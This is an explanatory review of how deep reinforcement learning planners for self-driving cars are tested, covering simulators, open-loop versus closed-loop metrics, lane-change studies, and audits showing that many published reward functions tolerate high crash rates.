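# How deep reinforcement learning planners for self-driving cars are tested, and what the tests show about safety

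## What a learned planner does and how it can be tested

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a program scores what follows, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with good scores become more likely. Over the past decade, a fast-growing number of researchers have applied this method to planners for self-driving cars. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, such as whether to brake for a cyclist, when to pull out, and which gap to take. Nearly all of this training happens in simulators, because the network learns by making mistakes and simulated crashes do no harm. Most of the testing also happens in simulators, which differ greatly in what they leave out.

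### Between perception and control

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design, in which perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a picture of the scene that includes the lanes, the drivable space, the traffic lights, and the positions of cars and pedestrians. The planner takes that picture and a route and produces a path with speeds along it. A controller then works out the steering, throttle and braking that keep the car on the path. Errors at one stage affect the stages after it. If perception places a lorry two metres from its true position, even a faultless planner will plan a path around the wrong spot.

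Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, divides the decisions more finely, into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as a lane change, working out the exact trajectory, and correcting deviations from it. Reinforcement learning papers mostly deal with manoeuvres or direct control, so what they call a "planner" may output "change lane left" or a steering angle. End-to-end systems combine perception and planning in one network that turns raw sensor data into a plan.

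### Learning to merge

For a car merging from a slip road onto a motorway, the *state* is the situation at one moment: the car's own speed and position, the distance left before the slip road ends, and the positions and speeds of the vehicles in the lane it has to join. The planner picks an *action*, such as an acceleration, several times a second. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by one time step and returns a *reward*, a number defined by the designer, such as credit for progress minus a penalty for crashing. The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action. An *episode* is one attempt at the merge. It ends when the car has merged, time runs out, or something makes success impossible, usually a collision.

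*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of merging. In the simplest, the planner controls only the car's speed, so that the car and a gap in traffic reach the merge point together. The reward typically includes a bonus for reaching the target lane.

Training aims at the whole episode and not at the next instant. It maximises the expected *discounted return*,

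$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the $r$ are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the simulator runs ten steps a second and a crash costs 10 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash five seconds ahead lowers the return by about 6 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it lowers the return by only 0.05, and a policy could come out ahead by racing for a closing gap and collecting a little progress on the way.

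In the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to output what the human driver did in each recorded situation. This requires no reward function and no crashes. But the recordings mostly show competent people in ordinary positions, so the network has little to go on once its own small errors have carried the car somewhere those drivers never were. A reinforcement learning policy is trained on the consequences of its own errors, but it needs far more data, an environment that permits unsafe actions, and a reward that somebody has to write. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, warn that the usual simple rewards for progress and collision avoidance may encourage risky behaviour. Rule-based planners don't learn. Engineers write the formula or decision procedure, which other engineers can inspect, but nobody can write a rule for every situation on a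 road.

One of the most popular algorithms for training a policy on its own experience, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), is PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between driving and adjusting. Several copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For each action the algorithm estimates an *advantage* $A$: how far the rewards that followed exceeded what a value function, learned alongside the policy, had predicted for that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only within limits. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

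$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ might be 0.2. If the policy waited for the next gap with probability 0.30 and waiting turned out well, the objective offers no further gain once that probability reaches 0.36. After several passes over the batch, the simulators collect a fresh one with the updated policy. The limit matters in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit.

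### What the tester has to choose

An *open-loop test* gives the planner a recorded moment and compares the path it proposes with the path the human driver took. The proposed path doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a *closed-loop test*, the simulator carries out the plan, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. Suppose a planner drifts 0.3 m sideways every three seconds. An open-loop test records an error of 0.3 m each time, because the next recorded moment starts from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, the drift adds up to 1.8 m after 18 seconds, about half the width of a motorway lane.

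The tester also chooses what the planner receives. A *privileged planner* gets the true positions and speeds of other road users from the simulator. This keeps the test fast and isolates the planning, but it leaves out perception errors such as missed pedestrians and phantom cars. A test on sensor data has to generate camera images or lidar points to match wherever the car goes. Computer graphics can produce these, but the results are somewhat less realistic. Reconstructions from real recordings look better, but Chen and colleagues list slow rendering and separate training for every scene among the drawbacks.

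Under *log replay*, the simulated road users around the tested car repeat their recorded movements and do not react to it. If the human driver merged ahead of a lorry and the planner tries the same gap two seconds later, the lorry does not brake, and the simulator records a crash that a real lorry driver might have prevented. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If someone made room for the human driver in the recording, the same gap opens for the planner, however it drives.

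Learned traffic comes from models trained on recorded driving, or from self-play, in which copies of one policy control all or most of the road users. Rule-based traffic follows a formula, and the usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) of Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It sets each car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

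$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The term with $v_0$, the desired speed, makes the car accelerate less as it nears that speed. The term with $s^*$, the desired gap, makes it brake when it gets too close to the car ahead. Treiber and colleagues use a desired speed of 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a time headway $T$ of 1.6 s, a standstill gap $s_0$ of 2 m, a maximum acceleration $a$ of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate $b$ of 1.67 m/s².

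If a car is doing 25 m/s, 50 m behind another doing 20 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 40 + 56.6 = 98.6 m, about twice the actual gap. The bracketed term is 1 − 0.32 − 3.89 = −3.21, which gives an acceleration of −2.3 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the rear car has slowed to about 24.8 m/s, the gap has shrunk by half a metre, and the simulator repeats the calculation. If both cars had been doing 25 m/s, the same gap would have produced almost no braking.

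Treiber and colleagues built the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, in a single lane, and they count it as an advantage that the model is free of accidents. In a safety test, this can be a drawback. IDM cars respond to the vehicle ahead without delay or lapses of attention, so a planner that pushes into tight gaps may avoid a collision more often than it would among human drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark built from recorded driving, notes that IDM traffic may also give an unfair advantage to a planner that itself runs on IDM.

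### Collision rate and time to collision

In a closed-loop test, the collision rate is usually the share of episodes that end in a crash, so three crashes in 200 merges give a rate of 1.5%. In open-loop papers, it is the share of planned paths that overlap the recorded positions of other road users, because a planned path can't cause a crash in a recording.

Crashes are rare, so many studies also measure near misses using *time to collision*, the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The pair above, 50 m apart and closing at 5 m/s, has a time to collision of 10 s. At a gap of 8 m, it would be 1.6 s. The measure does not detect tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. If both travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 5 m, the closing speed is zero and there is no finite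 time to collision, even though the following car covers that gap in 0.2 s.

### Why open-loop error misleads

Open-loop tests require few resources, use real sensor data and need no simulator. For some years, researchers commonly used them to compare camera-based planners, usually on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The main score was the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over the next one, two and three seconds.

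Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested what that score measures by entering a model that used no camera or lidar. Their AD-MLP is a small, simple neural network with 21 input numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It received no information about other road users. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, the best camera-based model in the comparison. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference was only two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check also used a coarse half-metre grid, which flagged about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions even though none of those drivers had hit anything. Zhai and colleagues call their model an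 "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

One objection was that the past positions came from a human driver and so hinted at what the driver intended. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed that input, and the network still matched the leading models on both scores. They attributed the result largely to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. They also fed blank images to VAD, a camera-based model. Its perception collapsed but its planning scores barely changed, so a good planning score did not show that the model was using its cameras. They also checked how often planned paths crossed the road edge, which the older scores did not measure. Paths from the network without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases, against 1.6% for UniAD,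 a leading camera-based model.

More varied data would help, but part of the problem is that an open-loop test compares the planner's path with a single recorded one. On the slip road, merging now and merging behind the next car may both be safe, but the planner scores worse if it chooses the option the human driver did not. A harmless three-metre difference also lowers the score more than a half-metre error that would make the car clip a lorry.

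Several groups have measured how loosely the two kinds of test agree. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39. Two of the models had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. Other error measures raised the correlation to about 0.65. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tried the two best of those measures on 82 model variants and harder routes, using a score that also counts infractions. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.56 in strength.

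On nuPlan, the ranking of two planners can reverse between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that an IDM planner scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop. A small network that received only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion scored 86 in open loop and 50 to 54 in closed loop.

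*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, attributing its problems to the choice of test data and metrics. *DriveE2E* (2025) partly supports this. On its benchmark, which covers a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes, AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error of the models tested and also drove worst in closed loop, with a success rate of 1%. So an open-loop test can at least identify a very poor planner if the scenes are hard enough. *DriveE2E* still treats closed-loop testing as essential for judging how well a model drives.

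### Ranking planners and estimating crashes

A closed-loop test can rank planners, but it does not measure how often a car would crash on a road. If one planner crashes in 1.5% of 200 simulated merges and a rival in 10%, the first ranks higher, and that may be enough for choosing between them. How often either would crash on a road also depends on how often merges as hard as these come up in ordinary driving. The better planner would have a merging crash about every 67,000 km if they come up once in 1,000 km, but only about every 6.7 million km if they come up once in 100,000 km.

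Simulated drivers that brake more reliably than people and position data without sensor error also distort the crash estimate. The ranking of the two planners holds as long as these distortions affect both equally. But any one of them makes the crash estimate wrong, and nobody can tell from the test alone how large the error is.

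## Highway lane-changing studies in small traffic simulators

In the most common kind of study, researchers train a policy for one manoeuvre, such as changing lanes on a motorway, merging from a slip road or crossing a junction without traffic lights. They usually use a lightweight simulator, which represents vehicles as rectangles moving along a road map and gives the policy the true positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

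Two popular free packages are highway-env and SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility). highway-env is written in Python and comes with ready-made motorway, merging, roundabout and junction scenes. SUMO simulates traffic on whole road networks and can import real maps. Aradi found in 2020 that SUMO was the most popular choice for modelling traffic. *Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a typical use of SUMO, with a three-lane motorway, 800 m to the exit, other cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and traffic that can be set to light, moderate or heavy.

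These simulators are fast partly because they model cars simply. The simplest vehicle model ignores tyre slip. According to Aradi, a basic model of the forces on a car takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as this one, and a detailed four-wheel model takes 100 to 300 times as much. The simplest model is accurate enough on a dry road for sideways accelerations up to about half that of gravity, so it does not cover emergency swerves or ice.

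### One set-up, step by step

In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) trained a policy to drive a 16.5 m articulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. Each episode starts with the lorry in the middle lane at 90 km/h, its top speed, and eight cars at random positions around it. The cars ahead aim for 60 to 85 km/h and those behind for 95 to 120 km/h, so the lorry has to overtake slow cars while fast ones approach from the rear. The cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), change speed more often than in normal motorway traffic, and never leave their lanes. An episode ends after 800 m or at a crash. The researchers deleted episodes in which the starting positions made a crash unavoidable.

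Once a second, the policy receives 27 numbers: the lorry's speed, whether there is a lane to its left and to its right, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each car. It then picks one of six actions: hold speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², brake at 9 m/s², or move one lane left or right. The reward is up to 1 point a second for distance covered. The penalty is 1 point for a lane change and 10 for crashing, leaving the road, or coming within 4.8 m of another vehicle.

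The policy is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the discounted return $Q(s,a)$ that would follow from each action $a$ in state $s$. The lorry takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum is the network's own estimate of the best it can do from there. At first the lorry acts at random, so that it tries everything. The share of random actions falls to 10% over the first 500,000 steps. Training lasts 2 million steps, or about 23 days of driving at one step a second.

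Hoel and colleagues tested the policy every 50,000 steps on 1,000 new random episodes, which totalled at most 800 km of driving. For comparison, they had IDM control the lorry's speed and a rule called MOBIL choose its lane. With their settings, MOBIL changes lane if doing so would let the lorry accelerate at least 0.1 m/s² harder and would not make the car behind in the new lane brake harder than 4 m/s². They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

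The best version used a network that processes each of the eight cars with the same weights. It completed every test episode without a crash and drove about 10% faster than the baseline, IDM with MOBIL. A version with an ordinary, fully connected network crashed in 14% of episodes. That version still scored 0.96 on the paper's performance index, where 1 matches the baseline, because the index is the share of the road completed multiplied by the speed relative to the baseline. A lorry that drives 10% faster than the baseline and crashes after 760 of the 800 m scores 1.045.

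The share of crash-free episodes can also be misleading. In another version, the policy chose only the lane and IDM controlled the speed. After 100,000 steps, the policy completed every test episode without crashing because it had learned never to change lanes. It didn't learn to overtake until about 600,000 steps.

### Two later studies

*Decision-making Strategy on Highway for Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares three planners over 2,000 training episodes: a standard deep Q-network, a "dueling" version that estimates the value of the situation separately from the value of each action, and IDM with MOBIL. Collisions stopped after 1,300 episodes for the dueling network, 1,700 for the standard one and 1,950 for IDM with MOBIL. The paper concludes that the dueling network is more promising for real-world use.

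That is weak evidence, because IDM and MOBIL are fixed formulas that don't improve with practice, so their 50 crash-free episodes at the end may well be luck. A planner that crashes in 3% of episodes completes 50 in a row without a crash about one time in five. A training curve also measures a policy that is still changing and, in most set-ups, still taking some random actions. *Dueling Deep Q Network for Highway Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) likewise presents training curves, in which the reward reaches its maximum after about 500 of 2,000 episodes.

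Yan, Cui and colleagues varied the traffic much more in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (June 2026). They used CARLA, a heavier simulator with full vehicle physics, but took the other vehicles' true positions directly from it instead of using camera or lidar data. Their car was limited to 36 km/h, and the surrounding traffic started at 18 to 22 km/h, more like a slow-moving jam than ordinary motorway driving. Each episode lasted at most 40 seconds.

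Their system combines learning with a fixed safety rule. For each of four neighbouring vehicles, a formula gives the gap needed if the vehicle in front braked as hard as it could. A table then lists which of four actions (speed up, slow down, hold speed, change lane) are allowed given the gaps. One deep Q-network chooses an action. If the table forbids it, a second network chooses among the other three, and if that choice is also forbidden, a third chooses between the remaining two. Covering every combination takes 11 networks. Some of the table's rules are debatable. For example, when the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is not free, the car may only hold its speed, not brake.

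Yan and colleagues trained their system in medium traffic, with 24 vehicles, and tested it at six densities from 8 to 44 vehicles. The surrounding drivers were aggressive, normal or cautious, and each type had its own following distance and attitude to the speed limit. The new system had almost no collisions at any of the six densities, whereas an ordinary deep Q-network crashed more as traffic got denser. In further tests, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way in when the tested car came near.

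| Test | Ordinary deep Q-network: crash-free | New system: crash-free | New system: manoeuvre completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | – |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 89.8% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 100% | 80.2% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 92.9% | – |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 92.7% | 81.5% |

On a wider road, the new system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. The paper's conclusion describes the system's behaviour as collision-free, which is true only of the tests without forced lane changes. The safety rule and the way the networks are combined strongly affect the results. With a single network in place of the 11, the share of crash-free episodes in the hostile two-lane test fell from 92.9% to 38.8%.

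Ten people also drove the simulated car in the same traffic, using a moving virtual-reality platform. Their safety varied with traffic density. Their results give a human score for the same task, but the simulator still controlled the surrounding vehicles, so the platform did not test how the policy performs around human drivers.

### Training and testing on one traffic model

Hoel and colleagues tested the policy on episodes it had not seen in training. This checks whether the policy has memorised particular traffic, but not whether it depends on IDM, because IDM drives the other cars in both training and testing.

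Suppose the lorry, at 25 m/s, pulls out 10 m ahead of a car doing 33 m/s. An IDM car starts braking at once and can avoid contact by slowing at 3.2 m/s². A driver who takes one second to react has only 2 m left and would need 16 m/s², well beyond the 9 m/s² that the paper treats as full braking. Because the manoeuvre that causes this crash on the road is harmless in the simulator, training among IDM cars does little to discourage it, and testing among them does not reveal it as a fault.

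The same problem applies to anything the simulated cars never do. In the 2018 study none of them changed lanes, so the policy could score 100% without being able to handle a car cutting in. The 2026 results suggest how much this can matter, since forced lane changes turned a perfect score into a crash in roughly one episode in eight on the wider road. Hoel and colleagues warn that their method handles only the types of situation it meets in training, and they recommend a separate safety check on each planned path. Testing one planner in several kinds of traffic, as the BehaviorBench benchmark discussed later does, addresses the problem more directly.

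### Random seeds and crashes per episode

Two training runs with the same code but different seeds can produce policies of very different quality. If each method is trained only once, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or a luckier run. Averages can also hide differences between runs. An average crash-free rate of 98% over five runs could mean five policies at 98%, or four at 100% and one at 90%.

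The 2026 results show signs of variation between training runs. One baseline, which switches to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) whenever the learned policy's action looks unsafe, was crash-free in 48.2% of ordinary merging episodes and 85.3% of those with forced lane changes. Hostile traffic should not make merging safer, so the training run may account for much of the difference. Yan and colleagues tested each method in merging over ten runs of 100 episodes. Repeated tests sample more traffic, but measuring how much a method's results depend on luck in training requires training it several times.

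Crash rates per episode are also hard to compare because episodes vary in length. The fully connected network of 2018 crashed in 14% of episodes, and the 2026 system crashed in 13.4% on the wide road with forced lane changes. But the 2018 episodes were 800 m long, while the 2026 episodes covered about 270 m at the car's average speed, so the rates are roughly one crash every 5.7 km and one every 2 km. The true distances are somewhat shorter because a crash ends the episode early. A rate per episode also doesn't distinguish a slow bump from a high-speed impact. Even a test with no crashes provides little evidence about rare crashes, and a later section works out how much driving that would take.

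### How the field measures safety

In *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted the studies that backed up a concern for safety with results, such as fewer collisions or consistently safe gaps. They found that 23 of 30 highway studies did so, along with 9 of 16 on merging and 10 of 16 on roundabouts. Only 5 of 18 studies on junctions without signals did so, although vehicles cross each other's paths there, while 17 of the 18 addressed efficiency, such as speed or waiting time.

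Studies that do measure safety often use different metrics. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 100 studies that used CARLA. They list the most common metrics as success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. Yan and colleagues also report average reward, which is harder to compare across papers because each research team writes its own reward function.

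Metrics with the same name can measure different things. In the 2026 merging test with forced lane changes, one baseline completed the merge in 97.1% of episodes but was crash-free in only 88.5%. Either some completed merges included a crash, or the two percentages use different denominators. In the ordinary exit test, the baseline with the IDM override would look nearly perfect on collision rate alone, since it was crash-free in 97.8% of episodes, but it took the exit in only 0.1%.

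Comparing scores across papers is harder still. One deep Q-network completed every test episode without a crash in a 2018 study, while another did so in 8.6% of two-lane episodes in a 2026 study. The networks, rewards, traffic and speeds all differed, so these figures don't show which network drove better. The 2026 network was also a weak baseline, which makes a 91-point improvement over it less impressive than it looks.

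Few of these policies are tested outside a simulator. In *Exploring Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues judged that the vast majority of the work dealt with toy examples in simulators, though they gave no count. Research on how well simulation matches reality has concentrated on sensors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), which reviews testing of automated driving in general, lists 107 studies that compared sensors or perception, nine that measured lane keeping or car following, five that directly compared real and simulated driving behaviour, and 23 that reported no metric. For a lane-changing policy that receives perfect positions, differences between simulated and real drivers matter more than differences in sensors.

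### The case for small simulators

Small simulators are useful because they let researchers study one decision at a time at little cost. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* that a simulated crash costs almost nothing and still provides useful experience. The 2018 policy could make thousands of mistakes, and its designers could retrain it from scratch with a different network.

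In the 2018 study, when IDM controlled the speed and only the lane-changing method differed, the learned policy and MOBIL performed about equally, with an index of 1.01. When the policy also controlled speed, the index rose to 1.10. Hoel and colleagues concluded that a planner should not completely separate decisions about speed and lane changes. Replacing the fully connected network with the one that treats all cars alike cut crashes from 14% of episodes to none. On a road, differences in weather, traffic and sensors could easily have masked both effects, and the fully connected network would have been too dangerous to test.

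## What reward functions imply about acceptable crashes

The 2018 lorry policy's reward gives up to 1 point a second for distance and subtracts 10 points for a crash. Ignoring lane changes, a lorry that drives the full 800 m at top speed takes 32 seconds and earns about 32 points. A lorry that crashes halfway earns 16 − 10 = 6 points, which is more than the zero points for one that never sets off.

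Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for flaws of this kind in published work. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely. They applied eight checks:

| Check | What counts as a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewarding a style of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A penalty for every lane change, which also discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
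| Preference order | Scoring a clearly worse trip above a better one | A trip that ends in a crash outscores a parked car |
| Indifference point | Accepting more crashes than people would | Driving outscores parking even with a crash every 120 m |
| Loopholes | Trained policies collect reward through unwanted behaviour | Racing cars stay in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
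| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | No term for comfort, so harsh braking costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Counting one outcome twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs (a hypothetical case) |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the policy learns well | All eight research teams that described their process worked this way |
| Incomplete description | Omitting details that define the task | Nine of the ten papers left out part of the reward, discount factor, time step or rules for ending an episode |

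In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) treat the last three rows as warnings and the others as flaws. They also list eight things a driving reward should cover, including obeying the law, fuel use and passenger experience. They judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one of these, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for a successful trip, a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They did not discount later rewards. The check covered nine of the ten tasks, because collisions were impossible in the other one.

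| Driving task | Successful trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 602 | −50 |
| Motorway | 1,358 | 674 | 0 |
| Town, CARLA's launch paper | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Town, CIRL | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Town, two-level planner | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Town, camera-based planner | 1,200 | 599 | 25 |
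| Racing game | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 |

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher score to crashing than to staying parked. One of the seven is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

When a reward function makes crashes acceptable, the usual reason is that the points for driving far exceed the penalty for crashing. In CIRL, a 2018 system trained in CARLA, the car earns its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, or 600 points a second at 60 km/h. It loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, which it can earn in a sixth of a second at that speed, and 1,000 points for spending one second in the oncoming lane.

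A crash also ends the trip, and the planner then earns no more reward for driving, so a successful trip still scores highest under all nine reward functions. The flaw matters when the safe choice is to wait or not to drive at all.

### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

Two rewards put the parked car above the crash, and for these Knox and colleagues worked out how much crash risk the reward accepts. The simpler one comes from a 2018 study by Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, in which a car has to cross a junction without traffic lights. The policy loses 0.01 points at every time step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds (20 steps), that a crash comes after 2 seconds (10 steps), and that a car that never moves runs into the time limit after 20 seconds (100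 steps):

$$G_{\text{success}} = 20 \times (-0.01) + 1 = 0.8$$
$$G_{\text{crash}} = 10 \times (-0.01) - 10 = -10.1$$
$$G_{\text{parked}} = 100 \times (-0.01) = -1$$

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At that point there are 0.835 / 0.165, or about 5.1, successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 m, and the trip that ends in a crash adds half a crossing, so the car travels about 5.6 × 20 m, or 110 m, per crash. Any policy that crashes less than once every 110 m therefore scores higher than staying parked.

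The other reward belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians, and its figure is 1.02 km per crash. (The audit's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to 1.02 km.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. They divided that distance by 37, an estimate of how many times higher the risk is with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, to get one crash about every 3,000 km for a drunk teenager. They also plotted drivers aged 50 to 60 as the safest group, though the lowest rate in the data is for ages 60 to 69, at one crash every 668,000 km.

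None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16-year-old. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, allows a crash rate about 3,000 times that driver's. Knox and colleagues report 2,000 times, but their inputs give the higher figure. The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor bumps, junctions are more dangerous per kilometre than open road, and LeTS-Drive's car moved at about walking pace. These differences could plausibly explain a factor of ten or even a hundred, but hardly one of several thousand.

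The junction result also holds under other assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the distance rises from 110 m to about 145 m. With a 60-second time limit, which Isele and colleagues used for junctions with blocked views, parking loses 3 points instead of 1, and the distance falls to about 50 m. For the reward to require driving as safe as a sober 16-year-old's, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million points, compared with 1 point for a successful crossing.

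### How reward shaping changes the best behaviour

If a policy is rewarded only for arriving safely, it has almost nothing to learn from at first, because it starts with random actions and hardly ever arrives. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, extra points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications.

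Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned points each time it approached the goal without losing any when it rode away.

A reward function can discourage a car from moving over to avoid a crash. The camera-based planner for town driving that Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde published in 2020 earns up to 1 point per tenth of a second for holding the target speed, and loses 0.25 points per tenth of a second for each metre it strays from the centre of its path. It loses 1 point for a crash, which also ends the episode. Suppose the car could give a wobbling cyclist more room by driving 1 m off centre for three seconds. It would lose 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 points. With the discount factor of 0.99, its future rewards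 total at most 100 points, so it would lose at most 101 by crashing. Moving over therefore increases its expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than about 7 percentage points. Without the penalty for leaving the centre, any reduction would be enough.

There is a safe way to add such hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

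$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. Points gained on the way towards the goal are lost again on the way back, so riding in circles earns nothing. In the cyclist example, the car would pay once for moving out and get the points back for returning, however long it stayed out. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other form comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe in this sense.

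### How rewards represent safety

Most reward functions for driving penalize danger only when the car hits something. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that the simplest design, which is also very common, gives a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under this design, a scrape in a car park receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

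Some designs set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and others scale the penalty with speed. LeTS-Drive's penalty is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, with $v$ in metres per second, so it is 1,500 for a crash at 1 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s. The penalty rises roughly with the energy of the impact, but it applies only if there is contact. A car that misses a cyclist by 10 cm receives no penalty, and a policy that does this regularly can earn as much reward as one that leaves 1.5 m.

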